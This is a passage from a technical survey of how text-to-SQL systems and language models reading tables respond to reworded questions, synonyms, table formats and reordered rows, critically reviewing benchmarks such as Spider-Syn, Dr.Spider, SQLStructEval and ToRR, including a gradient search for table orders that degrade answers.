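RAT-SQL feeds these links into attention, the part of the network that sets how strongly each word or column influences the others. The influence of column j on word i grows with this score:

score(i, j) = xᵢW_Q · (xⱼW_K + rᵢⱼ) / √d

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the vectors for the word and the column, W_Q and W_K are learned weights, and d is the length of the vectors being compared. The added term, rᵢⱼ, is a learned vector for the type of link, such as "exact match" or "no match". Wang and colleagues added it because ordinary attention was insensitive to matches, even when a question word and a column name started with identical vectors.

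If the user types "victories" instead of "wins", the word no longer exactly matches the Wins column, and Year is the only column with a link. The links no longer distinguish Wins from Losses, so the model has to rely on the word vectors. It returns 8 if it picks Losses, or 4,001, the sum of the years, if it picks Year.

String matching can be ambiguous even with the original words. The 5 in "Which years had 5 wins?" matches values in both the Wins and Losses columns, and only the word "wins" shows which column the user means. Wang and colleagues give a Spider question about cars in which "model" matches a column in each of two tables, and the right choice depends on how the tables are connected.

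Newer systems use language models for much of this work. *DeepEye-SQL* (2025) finds the relevant tables and columns in three ways. It prompts a language model to list them, has the model draft a query and takes the columns from the draft, and searches for columns whose values resemble words in the question. A language model can link "victories" to "wins" without a matching string because the two words appear in similar contexts in its training data. But the draft query still depends on how the model interprets the wording, and the value search depends on the user writing something close to what the cells contain.

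### Why repeated column names teach string matching

The people who wrote Spider's questions knew SQL and could see the database, so they tended to use its vocabulary. Gan, Chen and colleagues (2021) observe in *Towards Robustness of Text-to-SQL Models against Synonym Substitution* that most questions in Spider and WikiSQL explicitly state the table and column names.

A small calculation shows why such questions teach a model so little about synonyms. Suppose a model scores each of the invented team's four columns and turns the scores into probabilities. If the scores are equal, each column gets 25%. If an exact match adds 3 points to a column's score, a question containing "wins" raises the probability of the Wins column to 87%. Training raises the correct column's score in proportion to the missing probability, which is 75% without the match and 13% with it. The match therefore removes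 about five-sixths of the training signal for learning what the word "wins" means. When a user later types "victories", the Wins column no longer gets the 3 points, and the model has learned little else that would help it choose that column.

This problem varies by dataset. In *SQLSpace*, Srikanth, Bursztyn and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to label the features of questions in several datasets and found that exact column names are more common in Spider than in BIRD. Only 73% of GPT-4o's labels were correct, but the method also found that column names were rare in Spider-Realistic, a set of 508 Spider questions whose makers had removed or paraphrased them.

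### Synonyms for column names: Spider-Syn

To measure how much systems depend on matching strings, Gan and colleagues made Spider-Syn, a copy of Spider with synonyms in place of words for tables, columns or values. Four computer science students changed 5,672 of the 8,034 training and development questions. Nearly all the changes were to words for tables or columns, and only 27 questions had a changed value. The students used common words and were not trying to fool a model. They chose synonyms separately for each subject area, so "flight number" could become "flight code" in a database about aviation, although "number" and "code" are not synonyms elsewhere. They left "id", "age", "name" and "year" alone because none of these has a more common synonym.

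Four models trained on the original Spider lost between 21 and 29 points on the 1,034 development questions:

| Model | Spider | Spider-Syn | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNN | 48.5% | 23.6% | 24.9 |
| IRNet | 53.2% | 28.4% | 24.8 |
| RAT-SQL | 62.7% | 33.6% | 29.1 |
| RAT-SQL with BERT | 69.7% | 48.2% | 21.5 |

The effect of rewording is larger than these drops, because they include 161 development questions that are the same in both versions. On the 873 reworded questions, RAT-SQL lost about 34 points and RAT-SQL with BERT lost about 25. BERT probably helps because its word vectors were learned from a large body of ordinary text, where synonyms appear in similar sentences.

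The errors are where a failure of schema linking would put them. Gan and colleagues scored each part of the queries from RAT-SQL with BERT using F1, which combines the share of predicted items that are right with the share of right items that the model found:

| Part of the query | Spider | Spider-Syn |
|---|---|---|
| Selected columns, with operation | 91.0 | 69.9 |
| Selected columns, ignoring operation | 92.6 | 71.2 |
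| Grouping columns | 84.6 | 57.5 |
| Conditions | 77.2 | 71.5 |
| AND/OR | 97.9 | 97.7 |

The score for selected columns fell by 21 points whether or not scoring included the operation, so the model was mostly choosing the wrong column rather than the wrong operation. The score for conditions fell much less. One likely reason is that a condition often contains a value, and a value that occurs in the database can still identify its column when the question no longer names it.

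Gan and colleagues then gave the same trained model a list of the synonyms. If the question contained "nation", a program renamed the "country" column to "nation" in the model's input. Accuracy on Spider-Syn rose from 48.2% to 62.6%, recovering two-thirds of the loss without retraining. This is an ideal case, since the list contained the exact synonyms the students had used, but it is strong evidence that the missing string caused most of the failures.

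Some of the remaining loss may come from questions whose meaning changed. Gan and colleagues promise only that the original SQL query still applies, not that the two questions have exactly the same meaning. One question about dogs became a question about puppies because the database records dogs but has no separate entry for puppies. Someone who asks about puppies may well want only young dogs. To save time, the reviewers checked a list of substitutions for each subject area instead of reading every changed question, so they could have missed a synonym that was wrong in a particular sentence.

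Synonyms chosen by a program to fool the model did not always lower accuracy more than the students' synonyms did. Accuracy fell to 48.8%, about the same, when one program used BERT to suggest words that fit the sentence. It fell further, to 38.0%, when another program used the words with the nearest vectors, but that program turned "Which courses are taught on days MTW?" into "Which trajectory are taught on jour MTW?"

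These scores are now out of date. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) cites a score of 91.2% on Spider for a system built on o1-preview, a 2024 model, though it still lists schema linking among the core challenges. *SQLStructEval* includes a newer result on Spider-Syn, where GPT-5-mini answered only 22.9% of a 100-question sample correctly, compared with 74.1% on Spider. A gap that large probably comes from the set-up of these small tests rather than from the synonyms, because GPT-5-mini also scored 14.5% on a sample from BIRD and 12.2% on one from Dr.Spider.

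### Nine kinds of rewording: Dr.Spider

A question can avoid a column's name by using a synonym or by only implying the column. For Dr.Spider, Chang and colleagues gave crowd workers a short description of each database instead of its list of tables and columns, and the workers often did not mention the column at all. For example, "Show the name of teachers" became "Which teachers", which implies the name. Chang and colleagues call such a phrase a carrier.

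The nine types of rewording in the finished benchmark contain 7,593 questions. The best system at the time was PICARD, a language model fine-tuned on Spider that rejects invalid SQL while it is writing. The table gives its execution accuracy before and after each type of change, and its robustness accuracy:

| Type | Example of the change | Questions | Before | After | Robustness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
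| Operation word, synonym | "the highest number of" → "the most" | 953 | 72.6% | 66.3% | 88.0% |
| Operation word, carrier | "the number of singers" → "how many singers" | 399 | 85.0% | 82.7% | 96.2% |
| Column, synonym | "whose hometown is" → "born in" | 563 | 71.0% | 57.2% | 77.7% |
| Column, carrier | "the name of teachers" → "which teachers" | 579 | 86.9% | 64.9% | 73.0% |
| Column, attribute | "the greatest number of year" → "the longest" | 119 | 58.8% | 56.3% | 82.9% |
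| Column, value | "cats as pets" → "cats" | 304 | 82.9% | 69.4% | 81.7% |
| Value, synonym | "USA" → "US" | 506 | 72.5% | 53.0% | 69.2% |
| Several of these | | 1,351 | 74.4% | 57.1% | 72.8% |
| Sentence structure only | | 2,819 | 79.6% | 78.3% | 96.1% |

The last row works as a control. PICARD kept 96% of its correct answers when the words for operations, columns and values stayed recognisable and only the sentence around them changed. This suggests that its accuracy depends much more on the words that have to match something in the database than on the grammar.

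Column carriers caused the largest drop in points (22.0), while value synonyms made PICARD lose the largest share of its correct answers (31%). If a model writes "US" into a condition and the cells contain "USA", the query finds no rows. But value synonyms made PICARD lose 21% of its correct queries even under a scoring method that ignores values, so an unfamiliar value often led to errors elsewhere in the query too.

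PICARD's accuracy on the attribute type fell by only 2.5 points, but the published rates imply that it lost 12 of its 70 correct answers and gained 9 others. This type has only 119 questions, too few to rank it reliably against the other types.

Not all of these losses are misunderstandings. "Which teachers are aged 32 or 33?" doesn't specify what to list, so returning each teacher's ID along with the name would be sensible. That answer would still count as wrong under execution accuracy, because the reference query returns only names. The column-synonym example is also doubtful, because people's hometowns are not always where they were born. Only 5% of the paraphrases went to all three expert reviewers. Their agreement on those was moderately good, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

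Chang and colleagues also compared two versions of the language model T5-3B to see what string matching contributes. One version received the database values that matched words in the question, and the other did not:

| Type of change | Without matched values | With matched values |
|---|---|---|
| Column implied by a value | 68.7% | 78.1% |
| Value replaced by a synonym | 52.5% | 63.7% |
| Column implied by a carrier | 74.5% | 71.9% |
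| Column implied by an attribute | 89.1% | 83.1% |

The figures are robustness accuracies. Matching helped when the question contained a value, or something close to one, and seems to have hurt when the question gave only an indirect hint. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model comes to depend too much on matches and does badly without them.

In the RobuT tests, GPT-3 was more robust than models fine-tuned on table questions. Codex, a version of GPT-3 trained on computer code, showed no such advantage on Dr.Spider's reworded questions, where it kept 77.3% of its correct answers on average, compared with 82.0% for PICARD. Column carriers lowered Codex's accuracy from 80.8% to 51.1%. Dr.Spider's paraphrases were not written to fool a particular system, so this difference supports the suspicion that RobuT's design favoured GPT-3, although the two benchmarks differ in many other ways.

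### Paraphrases written from the correct query

If most of the damage comes from schema linking, paraphrases that refer to columns clearly should do much less harm. *Evaluating NL2SQL via SQL2NL*, by three researchers at Oracle, set out to test this. They gave a language model the database schema and the correct SQL query, but not the original question, and asked for ten differently worded questions that the query would answer. Because the model could see the column names, the researchers expected its questions to refer to them clearly. Any remaining drop in accuracy would then come from other aspects of the wording.

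They used 1,000 Spider questions, which gave 10,000 paraphrases per model:

| Model | Original questions | Paraphrases | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79.5% | 69.2% | 10.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.1% | 66.9% | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 77.4% | 65.2% | 12.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.9% | 42.5% | 20.4 |

The Oracle researchers conclude that models remain very sensitive to wording even after controlling for schema linking, and that small models are affected most. However, each model answered paraphrases it had written itself. Llama 3.1 8B may have done worst because it wrote the least accurate paraphrases, because it was the worst at answering them, or both. Giving all four models the same paraphrases would have separated the two explanations.

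A more basic problem is that many paraphrases may ask for less than the original question did. One Spider question asks for each continent's id, name and number of countries. Its paraphrase is "What is the distribution of countries across different continents?", which the Oracle researchers give as an example of a simpler sentence with the same meaning. A system that returns the names and counts has answered the paraphrase well, but it fails the test because the reference query also returns the id. For the invented team, the equivalent would be to replace "List each coach's name, wins and losses" with "How did the coaches do?" and mark the system wrong for leaving out the losses.

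Their other examples have similar faults. One question asks for the maker of the oldest car "and what year was it", but none of its five printed paraphrases asks for the year. Another asks which grade has the most high school students, but one of its paraphrases asks which grade "the majority" of students are in, and the largest grade may hold far fewer than half of them.

The main safeguard was embedding similarity. The Oracle researchers judged that paraphrases scoring above 0.6 kept the original meaning, and more than 98% scored above that. The question about the oldest car scored 0.53, so this check catches some lost information. But the "majority" question belongs to a group that scored 0.60, at the threshold, and the embedding of a long request won't necessarily change much when one column is left out.

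A small share of faulty paraphrases could produce the published drops. If every faulty paraphrase turned a correct answer into a wrong one, 13% would explain the whole loss for Llama 3.3 70B. In the SPENCE study, people rejected just under 15% of the Spider paraphrases they checked. Wording probably has some effect, because some faulty paraphrases will still get the expected answer, but the experiment cannot show how large that effect is.

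The evidence that schema linking was under control is also weak. The Oracle researchers divided the rate of missing and extra tables and columns in wrong queries by the rate in correct ones. This ratio fell from 13.7 for the original questions to 9.9 for the paraphrases, which they take as a sign of better linking. But at Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy, the share of wrong queries rose from 22.9% to 33.1% after paraphrasing. Multiplying each share by its ratio gives 3.1 before and 3.3 after, so if correct queries had the same rate of linking errors in both cases, the total number of linking errors hardly changed. The measure also cannot separate bad links from incomplete questions, because it counts a linking error when a query omits the continent id that the question never asked for.

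On BIRD, the published breakdown implies that Llama 3.3 70B lost only about 2 points, from 55.3% to 53.2%. As with SPENCE, paraphrases based on the correct query may have made some of BIRD's questions clearer.

The most useful part of the study compares rewording with repetition. GPT-4o mini answered ten paraphrases of each question and, separately, answered the original question ten times at a temperature of 0.5. The table shows the estimated share of questions with at least one correct answer:

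| Number of attempts | Original wording repeated | Different wordings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.0% | 67.1% |
| 2 | 78.6% | 76.5% |
| 5 | 80.6% | 83.3% |
| 10 | 81.3% | 84.6% |

Going from one attempt to ten added 5.3 points when the wording stayed the same and 17.5 points when it varied. Random choice therefore explains only a small part of the variation between paraphrases. Rewording also led to correct answers on some questions that failed in all ten attempts with the original wording, which suggests that some of the original Spider questions were hard to interpret.

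### When the query changes but the answer doesn't

A paraphrase can also change the query a system writes without changing the result. *SQLStructEval* measures these changes on 200 Spider questions. Reviewers checked its paraphrases strictly, which should exclude questions like the one about the distribution of countries.

For each wording, a model wrote ten queries. A program converted each one into a tree of its operations and ignored differences that don't matter, such as spacing, table nicknames and the order of conditions joined by AND. The most common tree among the ten is the model's preferred structure for that wording. Let s₀ be the preferred structure for the original question and s₁ to s_T those for its T paraphrases. The two main measures are:

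- sensitivity = (1/T) Σₜ 1[sₜ ≠ s₀]
- agreement = the share of all pairs of wordings, including the original, that have the same preferred structure

The bracket is 1 when the structures differ and 0 when they match. If the original question has structure A and its three paraphrases have structures A, B and B, sensitivity is 2/3, because two of the three paraphrases differ from the original. Agreement is 1/3, because two of the six pairs match. A question counts as sensitive if at least one paraphrase changes the preferred structure.

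| Model | Agreement | Sensitivity | Sensitive questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 32.8% | 62.2% | 180 of 200 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 49.3% | 46.2% | 154 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 65.5% | 28.0% | 103 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Opus | 75.5% | 17.9% | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.7% | 15.8% | 79 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.4% | 7.9% | 39 |

The two Claude models share a row because their published figures are identical in every column, which may be a copying error. The comparison also makes some models look steadier than they are if the paraphrase test counts a question as unchanged when the parser can read none of its queries. In a related test with ten queries per question, Claude 4.5 Opus averaged only 0.78 different structures per question, so the parser must have been unable to read any of the ten queries for at least 22% of the questions.

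Queries with different structures can return the same answer. Two wordings of a question about the number of singers in each country produced different queries. One used `COUNT(*)`, which counts rows, and the other used `COUNT(Singer_ID)`, which counts rows where the ID is filled in. The results are the same as long as every singer has an ID. So "180 of 200" is not a flip rate, and *SQLStructEval* doesn't report the accuracy on paraphrased questions needed to calculate one.

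Some queries with different structures return the same answer on one table but would return different answers on another. To find the invented team's best season, one query could sort the seasons by wins and keep the top row, while another could select every season whose wins equal the maximum. Both return 2001. If 2002 tied 2001 with seven wins, the first query would still return one season, but the second would return both.

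Random sampling can also change the preferred structure, since the models wrote their queries at a temperature of 1.0 where the provider allowed it. Suppose that a model writes structure A 60% of the time and structure B 40% of the time, whatever the wording, and that a coin toss settles ties. B will be the preferred structure in about 27% of batches of ten queries. Two batches will have different preferred structures 39% of the time, and with five paraphrases, the question has an 84% chance of counting as sensitive even though the wording had no effect. If the model writes A 90% of the time, the question will almost never be counted as sensitive by chance.

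GPT-5-mini is the model most exposed to this problem. With the wording fixed, it wrote more distinct query structures per question than any other model, and its most common structure accounted for only 65% of its queries on average. Each wording had only one batch of ten queries. A second batch for each original question would have shown how much of the model's sensitivity to rewording was random.

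A separate test in the same study gives a rough upper limit on how often random sampling alone changes the preferred structure. It kept the question unchanged and reordered the tables or columns in the database description. GPT-5-mini's preferred structure changed in 50.0% of these comparisons, compared with 62.2% for paraphrases. The 50.0% includes both random changes and any effect of the new order. If reordering doesn't make the preferred structure more stable, random sampling accounts for at most 50.0 of the 62.2 percentage points, and the wording for at least 12. For Gemini 3 Pro, the same subtraction leaves about 4 of 7.9 points for the wording.

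## Language models that read the whole table

A general-purpose language model can answer directly from the table without writing a query first. Its prompt contains an instruction, the whole table as text and the question. No separate program matches words in the question to words in the table, so typing "victories" instead of "wins" doesn't break a match that the system was built to use. But the model has to recover the rows and columns from a single string of text.

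### How a table becomes text

Serialisation is the conversion of a table into a string. Here are the header and last season of the invented team's table, followed by the same season in JSON, a common data format:

```
Year | Coach | Wins | Losses
2001 | Ortiz | 7 | 3

{"Year": 2001, "Coach": "Ortiz", "Wins": 7, "Losses": 3}
```

In the first format, nothing next to the 7 marks it as a number of wins, so the model has to match the third entry in the row to the third entry in the header, Wins. JSON repeats the column name beside every value, which makes the text longer. Both formats put the last cell of one row next to the first cell of the next, although the two may be unrelated.

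The model splits this text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. In most current language models, attention lets a token take in information only from earlier tokens. If the question comes after the table, its wording cannot change how the model represents the cells, only how the model uses them.

A model asked "What is the sum of wins after 1999?" can write "12" immediately, or it can first copy out the 5 and the 7 and then add them. Working in steps usually helps. In *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested models on 2,000 questions and claims about tables. Step-by-step reasoning raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 62.2% to 67.2%, and that of Table-R1-7B, which had extra training on tables, from 69.8% to 82.3%.

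Some systems also let the model write and run Python code. This prevents arithmetic mistakes, but code that counts rows when the user wanted a sum will still return 2 instead of 12. The order of the rows also still matters. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, models missed more errors near the top of a table, and using Python only reduced that difference.

Rewording the instruction ("Use only the table below"), the question itself, or the required answer format ("Reply with a number only") can change the model's answer. Changing the answer format can also cause false flips in scoring.

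### How models find the right cell

Wang and colleagues found across 16 models that attention spreads over the whole table in the early layers, narrows to a few cells in the middle layers, and widens slightly again towards the end. When they asked Llama 3.1 8B which nation had won the most gold medals, its attention in layer 14 concentrated on the cell "China" and the header "Gold".

They tested whether this attention affects the answer by blocking all attention to the table in one quarter of the layers at a time. Blocking either of the first two quarters lowered accuracy by 44 to 65 points in the five models they tested. Blocking the last quarter lowered accuracy by only 6.5 points in TAMA, a Llama model fine-tuned on tables, but the Qwen models lost a lot of accuracy whichever quarter was blocked. The models therefore need access to the table in the first half of their layers. The test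 doesn't show that focusing on a few cells produces the answer, because it blocked attention to the whole table, not just to those cells.

The evidence about the focus is only correlational. For 200 lookup questions, Wang and colleagues listed the 20 cells that received the most attention in layers 10 to 15. When the right cell was on the list, Llama 3.1 8B answered 65.6% of questions correctly and Qwen2.5-7B 71.2%. Without the accuracy for questions where the right cell wasn't on the list, these figures don't show how much the focus helps. Twenty cells is also a lot, since the invented team's entire table has only 20, counting the header. The right cell was on the list for 47% of the questions Llama got wrong.

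In *How Do Language Models Understand Tables?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested causes more directly with activation patching, which copies part of a model's internal state from one run into another to see whether the output changes. They found that models locate a cell by counting the separators between entries. They could also shift a model's focus to another column by adding a suitable vector to its internal state. The models only had to find a cell, which is one step in answering a question.

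Other studies link attention to mistakes without testing whether it causes them. Bhandari and colleagues rearranged tables for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and found a correlation of 0.90 between the change in how widely attention spread and the loss of accuracy. The published p-value of 0.037 is what that correlation would give with five data points, one for each kind of rearrangement. Wider attention doesn't always mean worse answers. Wang and colleagues found that attention was more spread out for tables in HTML than in Markdown, a simpler format, but accuracy usually differed by no more than 2 points.

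*Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports even weaker links between a model's internal measurements and the correctness of its answers. The main experiment gave Llama-2-7B 5,000 questions about films, along with the relevant facts as text. One score measured how much attention went to the facts that directly connect the question to the answer, and another measured how closely the model's internal state matched the supplied facts. The scores' correlations with correctness were −0.05 and 0.15, so they account for about 0.3% and 2% of the variation. The paper did not test reworded questions, so its results don't show whether "victories" draws attention to a different column than "wins" does.

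### The same table in 35 versions

In *The Mighty ToRR*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2025) measured how much the form of a table matters. They tested 14 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on ten datasets of table questions and related tasks, with about 100 examples from each. They wrote every table in seven formats, each in the original arrangement and with four separate structural changes, such as shuffled rows. This produced 35 versions of each example, all with the same instruction and question.

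Their robustness score is based on the gap between a model's best and worst result on each example:

robustness = 1 − average over examples of (best score − worst score)

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest robustness, 0.70, meaning its best and worst scores on an example differed by 0.30 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Mixtral 8x7B had the lowest, 0.49. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues describe the models as extremely sensitive to minor changes in format.

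The scores are weaker evidence for that than they seem, because each example is tested in 35 versions. If a model otherwise answered everything correctly, an independent 1% chance of a mistake on each version would lower its robustness to 0.70. Six of the ten datasets also use ROUGE, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer, so a model can lose points on them by phrasing the same answer differently.

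No format was consistently best. For any one model, the choice of format changed average performance by at most 0.06, but it often changed which model performed better. Kendall's W, which is 1 when rankings agree completely, was low when each ranking used a single version of the tables. Using ten versions instead of one raised W by more than 0.35 on average. Testing 50 examples in two versions gave rankings about as stable as testing 100 examples in one, so a tester with few questions can partly compensate by varying the format.

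### Rephrasing the request

Zhang, Ye and Zha (2026), in *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data*, changed both the tables and the phrasing of requests, and included a much newer model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. They compared three ordinary language models with four typed decision models, which are language models that return a probability for each of a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. One of the typed decision models, GPT-6 Luna Decisions, is built on GPT-6 Luna.

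The models had to classify 3,481 rows of data, check 2,000 claims against tables from the TabFact dataset, and spot anomalous records. None of these tasks involves an open question such as "How many wins did the team have after 1999?" Zhang, Ye and Zha changed the instruction or the names of the possible verdicts, but they did not reword the claims, which for the invented team might include "Ortiz had 12 wins in total".

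They count a decision as flipped if it differs from the model's decision on the original request, whichever of the two is correct. The denominator is all decisions, and an output that the scoring program cannot read also counts as a flip. The first table shows the results for TabFact, with the change in accuracy in points and GPT-6 Luna's unreadable outputs in a separate column:

| Change to the request | GPT-6 Luna: flips | Unreadable outputs | Accuracy | GPT-6 Luna Decisions: flips (accuracy) | Qwen3.8-27B: flips (accuracy) |
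|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (same request again) | 13.5% | 5% or less | −3.4 | 0.0% (0.0) | 0.7% (+0.1) |
| Options in reverse order | 14.4% | 5% or less | −0.9 | 12.3% (−3.8) | 5.8% (+1.4) |
| Options renamed A and B | 21.3% | 9.8% | −7.0 | 9.6% (+0.8) | 3.2% (+0.6) |
| Options replaced by synonyms | 47.6% | 43.7% | −32.0 | 6.8% (+1.3) | 5.1% (+1.2) |
| Yes/no question | 13.6% | 5% or less | +1.7 | 12.0% (+0.5) | 6.9% (−0.7) |
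| Instructions paraphrased | 10.9% | 5% or less | +1.2 | 8.6% (+0.1) | 5.1% (−1.3) |

Nearly all of the 47.6% consists of outputs the scoring program could not read. Without them, about 4% of the verdicts flipped. If unreadable outputs count as wrong, GPT-6 Luna was right on about 83% of the claims for which it gave a readable verdict, compared with 79.0% on the original requests. The synonyms therefore disrupted the form of its answers much more than its judgement of the claims.

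GPT-6 Luna ran at a temperature of 1, with its reasoning mode off, and changed 13.5% of its verdicts when given the same request again. Excluding unreadable outputs, no change in the table flipped noticeably more of its verdicts than that. GPT-6 Luna may still be sensitive to phrasing, because this much random variation could hide a moderate effect.

The result for GPT-6 Luna Decisions is clearer because it always gave the same decision to identical requests. Paraphrasing the instructions changed 8.6% of its verdicts but hardly changed its accuracy. Reversing the options changed 12.3% of its verdicts, and across the three tasks at least 92% of these changes went to the option now listed first. This is a preference for the first position, which an open question with no listed answers would not trigger.

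Phrasing mattered more when the models classified rows. Here the figures in brackets are changes in macro-F1, an F1 score averaged over the classes, in points:

| Change to the request | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Luna Decisions | Qwen3.8-27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (same request again) | 13.3% (+0.5) | 0.0% (0.0) | 1.1% (+0.7) | 0.4% (+0.1) |
| Options in reverse order | 13.7% (0.0) | 22.7% (−1.1) | 13.6% (+1.9) | 26.8% (+7.4) |
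| Options renamed A, B and so on | 18.2% (−1.1) | 7.6% (−2.6) | 25.5% (−4.3) | 30.4% (−11.4) |
| Options replaced by synonyms | 16.0% (+2.6) | 8.7% (−1.5) | 24.0% (+2.5) | 21.7% (−0.4) |
| Instructions paraphrased | 15.4% (−0.3) | 12.1% (−2.7) | 6.1% (+0.8) | 7.4% (−3.1) |

Unreadable outputs made up no more than 5% of any entry in this table, but they distorted another test, in which Llama 3.3 70B answered a yes/no question about each row. The scoring program rejected 54.8% of the model's outputs, mostly because the model wrote "Yes." with a full stop. When the program ignored capitals and final full stops, the flip rate was 13.0%.

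Shuffling the columns flipped 8.2% of Qwen3.8-27B's TabFact verdicts, and swapping rows with columns flipped 12.1%, while no rephrasing flipped more than 6.9%. For row classification, though, renaming the options flipped more of the model's decisions (25.5%) than shuffling the columns did (20.4%).

Many of these flips barely affect the scores. Shuffling the columns changed 8.2% of Qwen3.8-27B's verdicts but lowered its accuracy by only 0.8 points. Zhang, Ye and Zha explain that flips occur mostly in borderline cases, where a model is right about as often as it is wrong, so the gains and losses nearly cancel out.

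### Searching for the worst table order

An attacker can also search for the arrangement of a table that harms the model's answers most. Dong and colleagues first removed questions that depend on row or column order, such as those about the first row, so that rearranging the table should not change any answer. A table with eight rows and eight columns has about 1.6 billion arrangements, too many to test one by one.

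Their method lets the rows and columns mix during the search. An ordinary reordering assigns each row to exactly one position. A soft reordering can fill the first position with 70% of one row's vector and 30% of another's, as long as the shares for every row and every position add up to 1. These shares can change gradually, so the attacker can use gradients to find the changes that make the correct answer less probable. The search maximises:

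−log p(correct answer) − λ₁H(rows) − λ₂H(columns)

H is the entropy of the shares. It is zero when every share is 0 or 1, and about 1.22 for two rows mixed 70/30. Subtracting H pushes the search towards real arrangements, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how strongly. After 20 steps, which take about 10 seconds on one graphics processor, a matching algorithm converts the soft reordering into the nearest real one.

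Another language model, Gemini 2.5, scored how well each answer agreed with the reference answer, from 0 to 1. These are the results for WikiTableQuestions:

| Model | Original order | One random order | Worst of 20 random orders | Gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Qwen2.5 14B Instruct | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.61 | not possible |
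| GPT-4o | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.65 | not possible |

The gradient search reduced performance the most for every open model, but a single random order caused about two-thirds of that drop for the two open models in the table. The search needs access to a model's internals, so Dong and colleagues could not run it on Gemini 2.5 or GPT-4o. They do not report how much results vary when the same order is run repeatedly, so some of the drop from the worst of 20 orders may come from random variation between runs.

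Dong and colleagues found that changing the order of columns usually hurt performance more than changing the order of rows. They suggest this is because moving a column changes the sequence of words in every row, while moving a row leaves its text intact. Bhandari and colleagues found the opposite on the same dataset. Their larger models' scores fell from 36% to 30% when the rows moved, but only to 35% when the columns moved.

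To see how the attack works inside a model, Dong and colleagues examined one question asking which competition had the largest average attendance. The answer was the State of Origin series, with 62,202. In the adversarial order, Llama 3.1 8B's attention to the cell naming the series fell to less than a quarter of what it had been, and its attention to the attendance figure fell to less than a third. They conclude that the model retrieved the wrong evidence. But its printed answer breaks off just after giving the maximum as "62", the first two digits of 62,202, so the model may have found the right row and failed to finish. The judge gave this answer 0.1. If other low scores also come from rambling or unfinished answers, the attack is weaker evidence about how models find cells than Dong and colleagues suggest.

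These losses are much larger than those from rephrasing a request. One random order lowered GPT-4o's score by 17 points, while no rephrasing of the TabFact requests lowered Qwen3.8-27B's by more than 1.3. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ, and because guessing between TabFact's two verdicts would be right half the time.

### Models and tasks without a rewording test

There seems to be no published test that rewords open questions for the newest language models when they read the table as text. The closest experiments changed something else:

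| Model | What changed | Task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, Qwen3.8-27B | instructions, answer options, table layout | checking claims, classifying rows, spotting anomalies |
| GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 | damage to the table | open questions |
| GPT-5 Mini | row order | finding errors in the table |
| GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 | row and column order | open questions |

The effect of rewording on GPT-6 Luna is unknown for lookup, comparison and aggregation questions, and for the TabFact claims themselves. The published figures also exclude its reasoning mode, which might correct a misreading or make it worse. None of these experiments include the newest Claude and Gemini models.

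GPT-3's results on RobuT, from 2023, remain the most direct measurement of a general language model answering reworded questions from a table in its prompt. Research on general paraphrasing doesn't cover this task. *RoParQ* (2025) rewords questions from MMLU, ARC, CommonsenseQA and MathQA, none of which is a table benchmark, and the six exams in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* don't test table question answering either. Recent models have been tested on reworded database questions, but they answered by writing SQL, so they could rely on column names and a database engine.

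## Lookup, comparison and aggregation compared

A lookup question asks what a cell contains, a comparison selects rows or finds the largest or smallest value, and an aggregation counts, sums or averages. Each kind has its own trigger words and typical mistakes:

| Kind | Trigger words | Question about the team | Typical wrong decision | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | "how many" | How many wins did the team have in 1998? (4) | counts the row | 1 |
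| Comparison | "more than", "after", "since" | Which years had more than 5 wins? (1999 and 2001) | includes 5 | 1999, 2000 and 2001 |
| Superlative | "most", "fewest", "last" | Which year had the fewest wins? (1998) | ranks by Losses | 2001 |
| Counting | "how many", "number of" | How many coaches has the team had? (2) | counts rows, not different coaches | 4 |
| Summing | "sum", "total", "how many" | How many wins did the team have after 1999? (12) | counts rows | 2 |
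| Averaging | "average", "per" | How many wins per season did the team have after 1999? (6) | ignores "per season" and sums | 12 |

Mistaking a lookup for an aggregation does not always change the answer. If a system adds SUM to a lookup whose answer is 4, it still returns 4, because the sum of one cell is that cell's value, but if it adds COUNT, it returns 1.

An unnecessary SUM causes errors when the table already contains a total. Bhaskar, Tomar and colleagues (2023) observed in *Benchmarking and Improving Text-to-SQL Generation under Ambiguity* that text-to-SQL models tend to add a sum whenever the word "total" appears. If the team's table ended with a row of totals showing 22 wins, adding up the whole column would give 44.

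The system also has to attach a superlative to the right column. *ColloQL* (2020) describes a model that received the shortened question "smallest tiesplayed 6 years". It looked for the smallest number of years among rows with 6 ties, instead of the smallest number of ties among rows with 6 years. This mistake would go unnoticed with the invented team's table, where "smallest wins 4 losses" gives 6 under either reading because every season has ten games.

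### When a sum became a count

The summing mistake in the table is the one SQLova made when SAGE reworded the running example as "How many wins have a year later than 1999?" The obvious explanation is that "how many" triggered COUNT, but the other rewordings that Zhu and colleagues print point to a different phrase:

| | "after 1999" | "later than 1999" |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for "the sum of wins" | SUM (12) | COUNT (2) |
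| Asks "How many wins" | SUM (12) | COUNT (2) |

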